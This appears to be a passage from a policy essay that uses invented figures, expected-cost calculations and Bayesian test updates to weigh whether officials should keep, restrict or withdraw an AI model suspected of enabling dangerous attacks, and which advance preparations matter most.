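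They consider three options for the coming week, while the developer works on a fix. They can leave the model in service, restrict it to approved users, or withdraw it. Let p be the probability that the model gives outsiders a dangerous ability they could not get elsewhere. If it does, assume there is a 10% chance of an attack that week, causing $20 billion of damage, for an average loss of $2 billion. Restricting the model costs $100 million and prevents three-quarters of the loss. Withdrawing it costs $300 million and prevents all of it. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are

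leave in service = 2,000p

restrict = 100 + 500p

withdraw = 300

Restricting has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 7% and 40%. On Friday evening officials put p at 30%. They also have a test that detects a real danger 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no danger. All the figures are invented.

| What officials know | p | Leave in service ($ million) | Restrict ($ million) | Withdraw ($ million) | Best advice |
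|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday's report only | 30% | 600 | 250 | 300 | Restrict |
| The test finds the danger | 79% | 1,588 | 497 | 300 | Withdraw |
| The test finds nothing | 4.5% | 91 | 123 | 300 | Leave in service |

Of the parts prepared in advance, the restriction to approved users matters first. Without a list of those users, the officials can only leave the model alone or withdraw it, and at 30% they should withdraw it. Brennen recommends preparing a short-term containment plan for every AI system before release, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. The developer could then restrict the model on Friday night without waiting for an explanation.

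The test matters most because either result changes the advice. Testing lowers the expected cost from $250 million to about $162 million, not counting the cost of any restriction over the weekend. But it requires testers who can start on Friday night and a contract that lets them use the model without its safeguards. If lawyers only start negotiating that contract on Saturday, the result may not arrive until Wednesday.

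A test's track record shows how much weight its result deserves. Suppose the test detects a real danger only 60% of the time and raises a false alarm 45% of the time. A positive result would raise p to only 36%, and a negative one would lower it to 24%. Officials should restrict the model in both cases, so the test would not change their advice. Without past results, they could not tell whether they had this weak test or a more accurate one.

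Agreeing on a threshold beforehand would save time on Sunday, because the officials would already know that their advice should change at 7% and 40%. Without one, they would first have to agree on how much damage an attack could do and how much a shutdown would cost, probably with the developer on the phone. Having a named contact on each side would save part of Friday evening, but it would change the advice only if the delay would otherwise leave no time for the test.

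An AI forecaster would be most useful for estimating the 10% chance of an attack. If the true figure were 3%, the best response to a positive test would be to restrict the model, not withdraw it. But the forecaster's accuracy is least certain on conditional questions like this one, about a new AI capability with no market price to consult. Officials could still ask for its reasons and check whether any reasonable estimate would change their advice.

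Building an assistant to summarise the developer's logs could probably wait until Friday night. Engineers could connect a commercial model to the files and have a rough timeline by morning, as long as the model came from a different developer and linked each claim to a human-readable log entry. They couldn't do this if the developer withheld the files until Monday.
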